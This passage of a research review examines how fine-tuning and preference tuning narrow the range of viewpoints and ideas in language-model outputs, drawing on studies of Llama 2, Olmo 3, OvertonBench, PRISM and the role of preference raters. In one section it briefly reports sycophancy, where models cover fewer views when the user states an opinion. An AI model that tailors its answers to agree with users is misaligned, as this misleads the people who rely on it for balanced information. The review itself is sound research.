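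Using GPT-4 as the judge is another weakness, because it is itself a tuned model. *PERSPECTRA* (Nie, Omoomi and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models recognize viewpoints, using 3,810 arguments on 100 controversial topics. Models tended to overestimate the number of distinct viewpoints in a text. They also misread concessions, where a writer grants the other side a point before rejecting its conclusion. A judge that makes these mistakes could label a one-sided reply "both". Long replies have more room for concessions, so the error could inflate the difference between the tuned model and the base model.

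Lake and colleagues also asked whether the base model could produce the tuned model's replies. They gave it example replies from Llama 2 Chat and, in the most successful version, a summary of the reply it was meant to imitate. In that version, the closest of five base replies on LIMA-OE had an average similarity of 0.33 to the tuned reply, compared with 0.34 between the tuned model's own replies. On ConflictingQA the figures were 0.31 and 0.36. They conclude that tuning mostly selects behaviour that the base model already has. But because the summary gave away much of the content, the test shows only that the base model can write such a reply when told what to include, not that it would choose the same points by itself.

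The study covers models of up to 7 billion parameters and questions in English. Lake and colleagues found no evidence that tuning systematically suppressed particular viewpoints on these questions, but they warn against assuming that models handle diverse views well in high-stakes settings. Comparing a tuned model with its base model also can't reveal views that the base model lacks.

### Coverage and validity

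A yes/no question has only two sides, so the label "both" cannot show whether a response left out a third position. Researchers can test for that by finding out which views people hold and then calculating coverage, the share of those views that a response expresses, and validity, the share of the views in the response that people hold.

Suppose people hold five views on a question, and a reply sets out three of them plus one that nobody holds. Its coverage is 3/5 and its validity is 3/4. A reply that gives only the most common view has a validity of 1 but a coverage of 1/5. A model could raise its coverage by listing every position it can generate, but its validity would probably fall. Wu and Bodhwani make the related point that a diverse response can still contain views the relevant population does not support.

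Coverage can apply to one reply or to a set of replies, and tuning may change the two in opposite directions. Suppose a question has five possible views, and a base model answers it five times, giving one view per reply and four different views in all. The tuned model gives the same three views in every reply. Coverage rises from 1/5 to 3/5 for a single reply but falls from 4/5 to 3/5 for the set. ConflictingQA could not detect such a loss, because it has only two stances and a tuned model whose answer is always "both" covers them.

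### How many views a single reply represents

In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) had people judge how much of the range of opinion a single reply covers. They consider yes/no questions too unrealistic for a benchmark, so their test, OvertonBench, uses 60 open questions. Fifteen are on politically charged topics such as gun control, and the rest are on everyday values, such as whether children should look after their parents in old age.

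They recruited 1,208 people whose mix of age, gender, ethnicity and party matched the US population. Each participant answered three of the questions in their own words, then read replies from eight tuned models and rated from 1 to 5 how well each one represented their perspective. They also voted on at least ten statements by other participants. An algorithm grouped people who voted alike, and each group counted as one viewpoint. A reply covered a viewpoint if the group's average rating was at least 4 ("mostly represented").

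On gun control, the algorithm found six viewpoints. The reply from OpenAI's o4-mini covered two of them, a coverage of 0.33. Of the participants who answered the question, 66% held one of those two viewpoints, so the reply's coverage weighted by popularity was 0.66. The other seven models' replies covered none of the six.

| Average over the 60 questions | Coverage | Weighted by popularity |
|---|---|---|
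| Highest of the eight models (DeepSeek V3) | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| Mean of the eight models | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Lowest of the eight models (Gemma 3 27B) | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| A reply that covered one viewpoint | 0.17 | 0.52 (if the largest) |
| Viewpoints that at least one model covered | 0.69 | 0.77 |

The average reply covered more than twice as much as a single-viewpoint reply would, which fits the finding that tuned models put several views into one answer. It still left out about 60% of the viewpoints, which a count of "yes", "no" and "both" could not have shown. Seven of the eight models also scored lower on the weighted measure than a reply that satisfied only the largest group. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that ratings within large groups may be noisier, which would make an average of 4 harder to reach.

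The models also tended to miss the same viewpoints. If each model had an independent 39% chance of covering any given viewpoint, the eight together would cover about 98% of them, but they covered only 69%. Similarity between the models could explain this, but so could groups of people who would rate almost any reply below 4.

#### What the scores measure

OvertonBench measures whether people feel represented, which is a stricter test than whether a reply mentions their view. A careful summary of six positions could get a 3 from everyone and still score zero. This may have happened on gun control, but the ratings alone can't confirm it.

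The scores also depend on how finely the algorithm divides opinion. About 60 people answered each question, and the algorithm found between 3 and 19 viewpoints on the political ones, so some viewpoints belonged to one or two people. On diversity programs, for example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.25 for covering one of four viewpoints, but only 1.7% of participants, or about one person, held that viewpoint. Of the statements they voted on, participants agreed with 85% of those from their own group and 49% of those from other groups, so the groups differed in substance, but many overlapped.

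OvertonBench doesn't measure validity, so a model's score doesn't drop when its answers include views that nobody holds. It also tests only tuned models, so it can't show whether tuning raised or lowered their coverage.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues later estimated scores for three newer models on the political questions by using Gemini 2.5 Pro to predict how participants would have rated the replies. Grok 4 scored 0.35, GPT-5.1 scored 0.33 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.19, all within or below the range of the earlier models. Gemini 2.5 Pro's predictions had a mean error of 0.66 points, only slightly lower than the 0.70 from assuming that each person would rate a reply at the average of their ratings for the other replies.

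#### When the user states an opinion

Models' replies can also cover fewer viewpoints when the prompt reveals the user's own belief. Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026) found this in *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, using PluralEval, a test they built from about 1,200 Reddit discussions. The test breaks people's comments into single claims, groups the claims that match, and checks which groups a model's reply covers. The researchers attribute the narrower coverage to sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with the user.

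A user who asks a neutral question may therefore receive more views than one who begins with an opinion. This comparison varies the prompt, not the training, so it does not isolate the effect of preference fine-tuning. The method also treats rare and popular opinions mostly alike. After a peer reviewer objected to this, Mundada and colleagues agreed to describe the results as specific to Reddit, whose users are not representative of the public.

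### Coverage across many replies

In *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, Yang, Wenger and So (2026) measured coverage across a whole set of replies. The three tasks were to think of new uses for everyday objects, name unrelated words, and write Harry Potter fan fiction. Because these are creative tasks and not contested questions, the results concern the range of ideas and writing more than opinions.

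The paper represents each response as a point in a space where similar texts lie close together. A model covers a person's response if at least one of the model's responses falls within a set distance of it. A second measure, similar to validity, is the share of the model's responses that fall close to at least one human response. In the paper's example, four people suggest uses for a rope: lassoing cattle, lassoing cows and steers, making a swing, and wearing it as a belt. A model suggests lassoing cattle, making a swing, and using the rope as a lash. It covers three of the four human responses, and two of its three responses are close to a human one.

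Yang and colleagues tested five instruction-tuned models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. For comparison, they measured how well a second, equally large sample of people covered the first.

| Task | Coverage, models at temperature 0.3 | Coverage, models at temperature 1 | Coverage, second sample of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| New uses for objects | 20.8% | 49.5% | 88.9% |
| Unrelated words | 22.0% | 55.2% | 89.4% |
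| Fan fiction | 39.9% | 53.4% | 88.5% |

At temperature 1, between 92% and 97% of the models' responses were close to a human one, a slightly higher share than in the second sample of people. The models thus stayed within the human range but covered much less of it. The gap was largest for unusual responses. When responses from several models were pooled, each added model increased coverage by less, and the pool covered less than the second sample of people did.

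The size of the gap depends on how close two responses have to be to count as a match. On fan fiction, the models' coverage was 36% of the human figure with a strict cutoff and 70% with a loose one, but it stayed below the human figure at every cutoff tested. Yang and colleagues didn't test any base models, so their results can't show how much of the gap comes from tuning. They point to similar work by Zhang and colleagues, who found that people's preferences vary considerably while models' responses are fairly alike.

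### Moral dilemmas: a verdict with reasons

When a model has to give a verdict on a moral question and explain it, the task combines a forced choice with free writing. For *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) collected 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe something they did and ask whether they were in the wrong, along with 51,776 human judgments, an average of 32 per dilemma. To reduce the chance that models would remember the posts, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini rewrite them and kept only the 7.2% that it never recognized as coming from the forum.

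They asked ten models whether each action was acceptable, repeating the question as many times as there were human judgments. They then compared each model's share of "acceptable" verdicts with the share among people. The shares differed by an average of about 25 percentage points for the best GPT models and 28 for the best Claude models. Drawing the answers from a mixture of models reduced the difference to 22 points.

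The models' answers were close to people's where nearly everyone agreed. Where people were almost evenly split, the GPT models were off by about 34 points, and models often gave one verdict nearly every time, usually "acceptable". Any overconfident model would show part of this pattern, because a model that always gives the majority verdict is off by 5 points when 95% of people agree and by 45 when 55% do. The 34-point average means that the GPT models did not always give the same verdict, but they were still far more one-sided than people. As with the survey questions, random answers would have been close to people's where opinion was evenly split.

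Russo and colleagues used a language model to identify the moral values in each explanation given by models and people, and sorted the values into 60 types with help from five human annotators. The ten most common values made up 81.6% of the models' mentions and 35.2% of people's. Autonomy made up 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's. Nine of the ten most common values were the same for both, so the models mostly gave reasons that are also common among people, but gave the less common ones much less often than people did.

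Letting models write freely therefore doesn't always restore the range of views. These models could explain their verdicts in their own words, but they had to choose a verdict first, and an explanation of one verdict is unlikely to include the values behind the other. The study did not compare them with base models.

### Narrowing that developers intend

Some developers want their models to present several sides of a dispute. When Meta released Llama 4 in 2025, it said it wanted the model to be able to "understand and articulate both sides of a contentious issue", as Poole-Dayan and colleagues report. This aim also gives developers a reason to reduce variation between replies, since a model that matched a divided public by taking one side in each reply would give every user a one-sided answer.

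Instructions in the prompt can also produce such behaviour without retraining. In the study by Lake and colleagues, the URIAL prompt tells the base model to be helpful and respectful, give detailed information, and feel free to decline some controversial topics. These instructions may partly explain why the URIAL version is more consistent.

A model can avoid taking sides without covering many views. Meta said that Llama 4 showed a strong political lean half as often as Llama 3.3. But on OvertonBench, which measures coverage of viewpoints, Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.38 and Llama 3.3 scored 0.40. The difference is too small to show that Llama 4 was worse, but there is no sign that reducing the lean added viewpoints. Across seven models, those that people had rated as more politically neutral tended to have lower coverage, with a correlation of −0.41, though seven models are too few to establish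 a general rule. Bland centrist answers would produce this pattern, because they offend few people but also leave out most people's views. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) instead trains models directly for coverage.

Covering both sides is also the wrong goal for some questions. A reply that gives equal weight to both answers on whether dinosaurs were on Noah's Ark would count as "both" in the Llama 2 study, but it would be the false balance that Sorensen and colleagues warn about. A higher share of two-sided replies is therefore an improvement only on questions where both sides are reasonable.

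### How the survey results and the free answers fit together

Research on lettered survey questions and research on open-ended questions both tested Llama 2 7B before and after tuning. Tuning cut the entropy of the model's answers to the lettered questions by about half, but the tuned model mostly presented both sides when it could write freely. These results are compatible, though the questions differed, so this is not a controlled comparison.

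Each lettered option in a survey can express only one position, so a model that would normally describe three views in a free answer has to drop two. If it slightly favours one view, it may choose that one every time. Tuned models repeat themselves in both formats, choosing the same letter again and again or writing much the same balanced summary.

A summary that a fine-tuned model repeats across answers can be more informative than a single reply from a base model if it covers the main views. But it leaves out the same views for everyone who asks. With a base model, or a group of people, a view missing from one answer may appear in the next.

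It is still unclear whether tuning reduces the total number of views a model expresses across many free answers. After tuning, Llama 2 still expressed both sides of yes/no questions, but studies that allow more than two views mostly compare tuned models with people. A better test would give the same open questions to a base model and its tuned version, sample each many times, and measure coverage and validity in each reply and across all replies. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) provides part of this method. It identifies the perspectives in book reviews written by people and by models, then measures how many of the human perspectives the models cover and how closely the frequencies match.

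## At which training stage the range narrows

Most comparisons so far are between a finished assistant and either its base model or people, so researchers can't tell from them which round of training narrowed the range. To find out, they need versions of the same model saved between rounds, which few developers release.

### The early dispute over RLHF

The 2022 post from Conjecture at first attributed the sameness of text-davinci-002's replies to RLHF. OpenAI later explained that it had trained the model by supervised fine-tuning on answers written by people and on model-written answers that labellers had given the highest rating.

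The post also reports a test with random numbers. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, the base model davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42, while the tuned model strongly preferred 97. Changing the prompt often changed the number it preferred, but the top number usually had a probability of between 10% and 70%, compared with about 1% in an even spread. In another test, the author edited the tuned model's reply to "Are bugs real?" partway through and let the model continue. It usually adapted to the edit for a while, then returned to nearly the same ending, that each individual has to decide.

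A follow-up from the same company, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* (2023), repeated the number test with text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF. That model's answers did not concentrate on 97. Across four prompts, the base model's answers were not consistently more varied than those of the tuned models, and the narrowing was stronger in text-davinci-002 than in the RLHF model. The post suggested that the KL penalty, which ordinary supervised fine-tuning usually lacks, had kept the RLHF model close to its starting point.

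The follow-up measured only how certain the models were about the next number. One commenter objected that a model can have many options for each word and still produce similar texts, and had found text-davinci-003's poems far more alike than text-davinci-002's. The post acknowledged that OpenAI's GPT-4 report showed lower entropy after RLHF.

Some of the example answers in text-davinci-002's supervised training came from earlier OpenAI models. If those models had been through RLHF, text-davinci-002 could have copied their narrowness. The follow-up called this unlikely because text-davinci-003 did not show the same narrowness. Outsiders couldn't check because OpenAI had not published the data.

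### Olmo 3 after each stage

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) tested the Olmo 3 base model and 12 versions from different stages of post-training, all with 7 billion parameters. Each version answered every prompt 16 times across 15 tasks, including summaries, code, mathematics, stories and value-laden questions.

The versions form three lines that start from the same base model. Think models write out their reasoning before they answer. Their SFT data consist of about 2.3 million reasoning traces with answers, all generated by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Instruct models answer directly. Their roughly 2.2 million SFT examples come from more sources, including three versions of GPT. Both lines then go through DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The six RL-Zero models skip SFT and DPO and go straight from the base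 model to reinforcement learning.

The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity. Diversity here means the average distance in meaning between the 16 answers to a prompt. PRISM is a collection of prompts on value-related topics, written by people from 75 countries.

| Line and task | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
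| Think, average of 15 tasks | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct, average of 15 tasks | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero, average of 15 tasks | none | none | −7 | 93% |
| Think, PRISM | −75 | −3 | +1 | 22% |
| Instruct, PRISM | −65 | −11 | −1 | 22% |
| RL-Zero, PRISM | none | none | −5 | 95% |

Karouzos and colleagues attribute Think's 78% loss on PRISM to its SFT data, which came from two models and so couldn't represent the range of perspectives that such prompts call for. But Instruct's SFT data came from more sources, and although its more varied example answers made the loss at SFT smaller, Instruct also ended 78% below the base model.

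Instruct's SFT started from the Think model after SFT, rather than from the base model. That Think model had on average only 38% of the base model's diversity. The second round of SFT raised the average to 62%, then DPO cut it to 39% and reinforcement learning to 34%. On PRISM, diversity fell to 25% of the base level after the first round of SFT, rose to 35% after the second, then fell to 24% after DPO and 22% after reinforcement learning. SFT can therefore restore some diversity as well as remove it, depending on the training examples and the model it starts from.

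Measuring each loss against the base model understates the effect of the later stages. DPO lowered Think's diversity by only 4 points, but Think had just 38 left, so it lost about a tenth of what remained. Instruct lost 23 of its remaining 62 points, or more than a third. On PRISM, DPO removed about 11% of Think's remaining diversity and 32% of Instruct's. Karouzos and colleagues think DPO has less effect on a model that has already narrowed, because the preferred and rejected answers are then both close to what the model would write anyway.

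The stage at which the range narrows most also varies by task within one model. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, Instruct lost 8% at SFT and 48% at DPO. On WildBench, a set of requests from real users, it lost 61% at SFT and 2% at DPO.

The RL-Zero results show that reinforcement learning does not necessarily make a model repetitive. These models also remained much like the base model in other respects. When GPT-4.1-mini compared replies to PRISM prompts, it rated the RL-Zero models' replies above the base model's 52% to 63% of the time. It rated the final Think and Instruct models' replies above the base model's more than 90% of the time. The results also provide little evidence about RLHF itself, because Olmo 3's preference step used DPO.

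### What the diversity scores capture

For their main score, Karouzos and colleagues converted each answer into a sentence embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar content, and averaged the distances between all pairs of answers to the same prompt. Zero means the answers are practically the same, and a value near one means they have little in common. On PRISM, the average fell from 0.41 in the base model to 0.09 in the finished models of both lines. But a separate measure of distinct words and phrases rose from 0.24 to at least 0.70, so the finished models used more varied language to write about much the same things.

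Embedding distance is a poor measure of opinion. One reply in favour of car-free streets and one against would both discuss traffic, shops and access, so their embeddings could be close. A reply on another subject would be far from both without expressing any view on the question. Base models do go off topic, so some of the 78% may have come from that rather than from differences of opinion.

Entailment-based diversity comes closer to measuring disagreement. A classifier reads two sentences and estimates the probability that one implies the other (entailment), that they contradict each other, or that neither is the case. The score for a pair is

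1 − P(entailment) + P(contradiction)

A pair with a 70% probability of contradiction and a 10% probability of entailment scores 1.6, and a pair with those probabilities reversed scores 0.4. An average above 1 means contradictions outweigh agreements.

| PRISM, entailment-based diversity | After SFT | After DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 1.04 | 1.07 | 1.04 |
| Instruct | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

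The base model scored 1.09. SFT again accounts for the fall on this measure, and DPO slightly raised the score in both lines. The Think model's answers still contradicted each other more often than they agreed, although their embedding distance had fallen by more than three quarters. Karouzos and colleagues can't tell whether those contradictions reflect different stances or inconsistency.

The classifier also has a weakness with long replies. It works on single sentences, so the researchers paired sentences by position, the first with the first and so on. Answers to PRISM prompts averaged about 720 words, and by the tenth sentence two replies may be on different points. The classifier would then detect neither agreement nor contradiction, and the score would move towards 1 whatever the replies argued. Neither score measures the number of viewpoints, and Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge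 that they cannot say which perspectives disappeared.

### Whether written reasoning makes the answers alike

Think models reason at length before answering, and this reasoning might lead them to the same answer each time. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues gave the models an empty reasoning block, so they had to answer immediately. In the main test they had removed the reasoning before scoring, so both tests compare only final answers.

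On PRISM, the final Think model's diversity rose from 0.091 to 0.102, a negligible change next to the base model's 0.408. The narrowing on these prompts therefore comes from what the model learned and does not depend on reasoning aloud. Karouzos and colleagues extend this conclusion to every task, but their figures for summaries contradict it. On summaries of Reddit posts, diversity rose from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353, and it roughly doubled on two sets of news articles. The summaries also got worse. On one of the news sets, the share that the judge preferred to a human-written reference fell from 98% to 50%, so the added variety may be mostly poorer summaries.

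### Separating quality control from real narrowing

A base model that gets half of its sums wrong will give more varied answers than a model that gets nearly all of them right. Training that removes the errors reduces variety harmlessly. To separate this effect from real narrowing, Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity twice on six tasks with checkable answers, once over all 16 answers and once over only the correct ones. If diversity falls as much among the correct answers as among all of them, the model has dropped valid alternatives.

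The share of the loss that was real narrowing varied widely by task. It was about 83% on IFEval, where the model has to follow instructions such as format constraints, 57% to 64% in mathematics, 38% on one set of programming problems, and under 10% on another. Lake and colleagues' finding for Llama 2, that tuning mostly removed unhelpful content, can therefore hold for some tasks but not others.

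PRISM has no answer key, so the method doesn't work for questions of opinion. The judge's strong preference for the tuned models' replies suggests that quality control explains part of the loss there too, but it can't show how much. As in the Llama 2 study, the judge may also have marked down blunt opinions.

### The preference step on its own

SFT comes first and removes so much of the range that a study of the whole process may reveal little about preference tuning. In *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025) compared preference-tuned models with counterparts, most of which had only instruction tuning. They used five pairs of open models with 7 billion parameters and asked whether each model could stand in for a population of different people.

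Varied answers don't by themselves show that people in a population think differently, because answers will also vary if everyone is equally unsure. Murthy and colleagues therefore compared the variation in one simulated person's answers with the variation between different simulated people. They created these people either by raising the sampling temperature or by putting text before the question. The text was a description giving race, gender, home town, age and occupation, or, as controls, unrelated text or scrambled words.

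#### Colours and concepts

In the first experiment, 150 simulated people each named the colour they most associated with each of 199 words, and did this twice. People tend to agree about "chalk" and disagree about "obligation". The score for each word is the gap between the average difference within a person and the average difference between people, divided by √2. For example, if one person's two choices differ by 20 units and two people's choices differ by 40, the score is 20/√2, or about 14. A score of zero means that two people's choices differ, on average, by as much as one person's two choices. Real people scored 15.82 on average.

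No model came near that figure, and most of the gap between models and people existed without preference tuning. Tuning lowered the score by a further 0.5 on average, a statistically clear effect but only about 3% of the human value.

In the second experiment, people and models judged which of two things is more like a third, for example whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. A clustering method estimated the probability that the population held more than one concept of each word. Among people, this probability was 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for American politicians. Most models were far below both figures, and preference tuning lowered the probability by another 0.08. Unlike people, the models did not show more disagreement about politicians than about animals. Murthy and colleagues speculate that developers may have tuned models more heavily on political subjects.

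In both experiments, the Gemma models did not follow the general pattern in at least some conditions. Unrelated or scrambled text varied the answers more than the descriptions of people did, which makes it doubtful that the variety reflected what different people think.

#### How cleanly the pairs isolate preference tuning

Only some of the pairs compare the same model before and after one preference-tuning step. Starling is Openchat with further preference tuning, and Tulu 2 DPO is Tulu 2 with DPO. The two Zephyr models share a base model with their counterparts but had different supervised training, which could explain part of the difference.

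The study had to exclude the pair that would have tested RLHF with human raters, Llama 2 and Llama 2 Chat, because the base model gave too many invalid answers in both experiments. Tulu 2 was also excluded from the colour test. The remaining pairs all used preferences from language models. The study is therefore good evidence that preference tuning can reduce variety after instruction tuning, but the reduction was small, and the evidence covers only AI feedback and tests of associations and similarity judgments.

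### Which stance a model settles on

The stage that narrows a model's answers is not necessarily the one that determines which opinion they express. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tuned four Llama 3 and Qwen 3 base models themselves and tracked the models' opinions through training. They took 550 questions on 11 topics from PRISM after finding that many of its prompts were purely factual. Some of Olmo 3's narrowing on PRISM may therefore be on factual questions, where answers should agree.

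GPT-4o read five replies to each question and estimated the probability that each one supported, opposed or stayed neutral on the topic, and the researchers averaged these probabilities by topic. SFT on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, raised the neutral share on immigration by 38 percentage points in the smaller Llama model, mostly in the first tenth of training. SFT on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions and answers, barely changed the neutral share but raised support by 15 points. The models had taken on the main stance of their training examples, as 72% of the relevant WildChat answers were neutral and 67% of the relevant Alpaca answers were supportive.

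Bhatia and colleagues then applied three preference methods, which were DPO, a variant of it called SimPO, and PPO, the algorithm used in much RLHF. In the results for three topics, the neutral share fell by between 5 and 24 points, and SimPO raised support on climate change by 27 points. They describe the changes from preference tuning as minimal, but these shifts are not negligible, though they are smaller than the largest one from SFT.

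The preferred and rejected answers in these standard datasets seldom took different sides, so they provided little training signal to change the models' positions. The researchers therefore made 9,453 pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. When they marked the supportive answers as preferred, the effect depended on the training method. In the smaller Llama model, DPO raised support on immigration by 53 points and SimPO raised it by 15, while PPO barely changed it. PPO had a larger effect when the researchers weakened the KL penalty.

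An average stance does not measure how much a model's replies vary. A topic could show 50% support and 50% opposition because the model's replies to the same question differ, or because it always gives supportive replies to half of the questions and opposing replies to the rest. The study shows where a model's opinion comes from, but not how consistently the model expresses it.

### The effect of the chat template

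Tuned models normally receive prompts inside a chat template, a fixed pattern of markers showing where the user's message ends and the assistant's reply begins. Base models do not, so when the two are compared, they differ in prompt format as well as training.

In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) changed only the format of the prompt. They gave five tuned models the same instructions with the full template and as plain text, on nine tasks such as explaining something or continuing a story. Plain text produced more varied output in 41 of 45 comparisons. When asked for a random news item 1,024 times with the template, a model wrote overwhelmingly about science, while the plain prompt also produced sport, health and politics. Replacing the template's markers with meaningless ones increased variety only a little, and even the plain words "user" and "assistant" reduced it.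 The 2022 post reported a similar effect in text-davinci-002, which chose numbers much more evenly when the prompt looked like a Python session, but less so when the same code appeared inside a chat.

The chat template can reduce variety even without preference tuning. Two of the five models, Tülu 3 after SFT and an early Mistral Instruct, had received only supervised training, and plain-text prompts gave more varied output than templated ones in 17 of their 18 comparisons. Yun and colleagues also trained a small Llama model on the same examples with and without the template. The version trained without it gave more varied output on eight of nine tasks and followed instructions about as well. Dropping the template only at the time of use lowered the score for following instructions from 0.31 to 0.16.

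Part of the measured difference between base and tuned models may come from the template, which cues habits learned in SFT. The difference still matters to users, because chat products add the template to everything they type. Emptying Olmo 3's reasoning block is a different intervention from removing the template, so the two studies don't conflict. But Yun and colleagues measured meaning and topics, so their results don't show that a plain prompt brings back missing opinions.

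### Why "RLHF causes it" is too simple

SFT accounts for the largest loss of diversity in both model families whose makers released every stage. Ziaei found that in Tülu 3 it removed half of the spread in survey answers, and later stages changed little. In Olmo 3, SFT removed most of the diversity on value-laden prompts in both the Think and Instruct lines, and DPO then removed a substantial part of what remained in Instruct. In the smaller models that Murthy and colleagues tested, preference tuning usually reduced diversity modestly further. Different measures give conflicting evidence for OpenAI's early models, and outsiders can't separate the effects of the stages in current commercial models.

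The stage at which models lose the most variety differs by task. Karouzos and colleagues cite earlier work that found the steepest loss at DPO in story writing, at the reward step in creative tasks, and at SFT in reasoning. Preference methods tend to concentrate probability on the higher-scoring answer, but how much variety they remove depends on how much SFT has left, how far the compared answers differ, and how strongly the KL penalty limits changes to the model.

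SFT can pass on the effects of another model's preference tuning, because the example answers often come from models that have already been through post-training. WildChat's replies came from GPT-3.5, and Bhatia and colleagues link the neutrality of those replies to that model's tendencies. DeepSeek-R1, one of the two models behind Think's examples, had been trained with preference reward models. Measuring a new model after each stage therefore shows when its range narrows, but not whether the narrowing originated in SFT or in the other model's preference tuning. To separate these causes, researchers would have to run SFT on answers written by many different people, run it again on answers from tuned models, and then apply the same preference step to both.

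## Preference data: who rates, what they favour and what they are offered

Recruiting a wider range of people to rate a model's answers helps broaden its opinions only if the choice of raters narrowed them. Preference data may also be narrow because people of all kinds favour familiar answers, or because the answers they are shown all take much the same view.

### Who the raters are

Early preference datasets relied on few people. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT in 2022. Anthropic's HH dataset, a public collection of judgments about helpfulness and harmlessness, has 169,352 comparisons by 115 people. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* that 28 of those people made most of the comparisons.

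PRISM, the source of the value-related prompts in the Olmo 3 tests, was an attempt to widen the pool of raters. Its creators recruited 1,500 people in 75 countries, and matched samples of 300 in the United Kingdom and the United States to the census by age, gender and ethnicity. According to *PRISM-X* (2026), a later study that builds on the dataset, participants first described their values and how they thought an AI should behave. They then wrote their own opening prompts and rated answers from up to four models on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The models had to keep their answers under 50 words so that length would not sway the ratings.

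*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) uses these ratings to examine how the choice of raters affects which existing model ranks highest. Large representative samples mostly led to better choices for the population than small or restricted ones, and samples from a single group tended to serve everyone else worse. Averages could hide this, as in the United States, where samples of 100 white raters seemed to do better for the population as a whole than representative samples of 100 but left non-white people worse off. Whichever model won, a large share of participants preferred another, so no choice of raters can satisfy everyone if they all use the same model.

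A pool of raters can be diverse without being representative. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) calls a pool diverse if its members differ in a wide range of relevant ways, and representative if its makeup roughly matches the population's. Neither property matters if the raters only apply the developers' standards, but representation becomes a matter of fairness if they have some authority to decide how a model should behave.

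In much current work the rater is another language model. Song's *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a shift towards AI judges, which cost less and give more reproducible results than people. Some developers use an existing model as the judge, some give the judge written principles to apply, and some have the model in training judge its own answers. AI judges tend to favour longer answers, answers from their own model family and whichever answer they see first. Developers can average several judges to reduce random errors, but this doesn't remove preferences the judges share. UltraFeedback, a popular public dataset, takes its judgments from GPT-4, so in effect it has a single rater. The leading companies don't publish enough for outsiders to know how much of their preference data still comes from people.

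### Experiments that change the raters

To isolate the effect of the raters, researchers need different people to rate the same answers to the same prompts. In PRISM, only one person rated the answers to each prompt, so selecting different raters also changes the topics and answers. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) compares training on the full PRISM pool with training that favours demographically representative panels. It cautions that the training data differ between these conditions, which can affect how much a model changes even when the number of updates is the same.

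In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers to gender-related prompts. Each person rated five answers, all drawn from the same set of 1,761, for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. The researchers then used DPO to train separate versions of seven models on equal numbers of ratings from women and men, liberals and conservatives, or White and Black participants.

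Models trained on women's ratings wrote less toxic answers than models trained on men's. Answers scored higher for emotional awareness when models were trained on liberals' rather than conservatives' ratings, or on White rather than Black participants' ratings. Each difference was between 3 and 5 percentage points. But these results cover toxicity and emotional awareness, not the range of opinions in the answers. The researchers also sampled at temperature 0, which gives one answer per prompt, so the test could not detect whether a model's answers had become more or less varied.

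Raters within each group also disagreed. Ali and colleagues report within-group agreement on toxicity of 0.33 to 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. They therefore also compared five ways of handling disagreement, using ratings from all participants. The table shows the change in toxicity relative to the untuned models.

| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity |
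|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| The average rating for each answer | −0.229 |
| The majority rating | −0.158 |
| The first rater's rating only | −0.146 |
| Only answers on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Judging by the table, using information from all the raters seems to help. This is a narrower conclusion than that of Ali and colleagues, who say developers should preserve disagreement instead of treating it as noise. Averaging erases the disagreement about each answer, yet it worked almost as well as keeping every rating. Training on unanimous ratings may also have worked poorly because there was too little data, since raters disagreed about some 85% of the answers, leaving only about 260 for training.

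Demographic groups are also a rough guide to what individuals want. Agis Lerner, Ash and colleagues (2024), in *Whose Preferences?*, asked 1,000 people whether a moderator should treat two similar comments about different social groups alike. The answers varied with age, politics and education. The researchers then trained classifiers to predict these answers, using data from one group at a time. A classifier trained on a group's own answers usually predicted them no better than classifiers trained on other groups' answers. These classifiers are not chat models, but the result is a reason not to assume that a model will serve a group well because members of that group rated its training data.

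There is little evidence that a different rater pool widens a model's range of views. The experiments show that raters can shift a model's average behaviour, but did not measure how much its opinions vary or how many viewpoints it covers.

### What raters favour

Raters with very different backgrounds may still share some tastes. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that one of these is typicality bias, a preference for familiar and predictable text. They cite psychological research in which people liked things more after repeated exposure and judged statements more truthful when they were easy to process. They measure typicality by the probability that a base model gives to a text, since base models learn which texts are common.

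They write the reward for an answer as

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, r_true is the answer's actual usefulness, and ε is noise. π_ref(y | x) is the probability of the answer under the base model, and α is the strength of the bias. If α is positive, the more typical of two equally useful answers gets the higher reward.

To estimate α, the researchers used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They picked 6,874 pairs of answers that had the same prompt and equal correctness ratings. They computed each answer's average log probability per token under two large base models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5, and tested whether the difference within a pair predicted which answer people rated more helpful.

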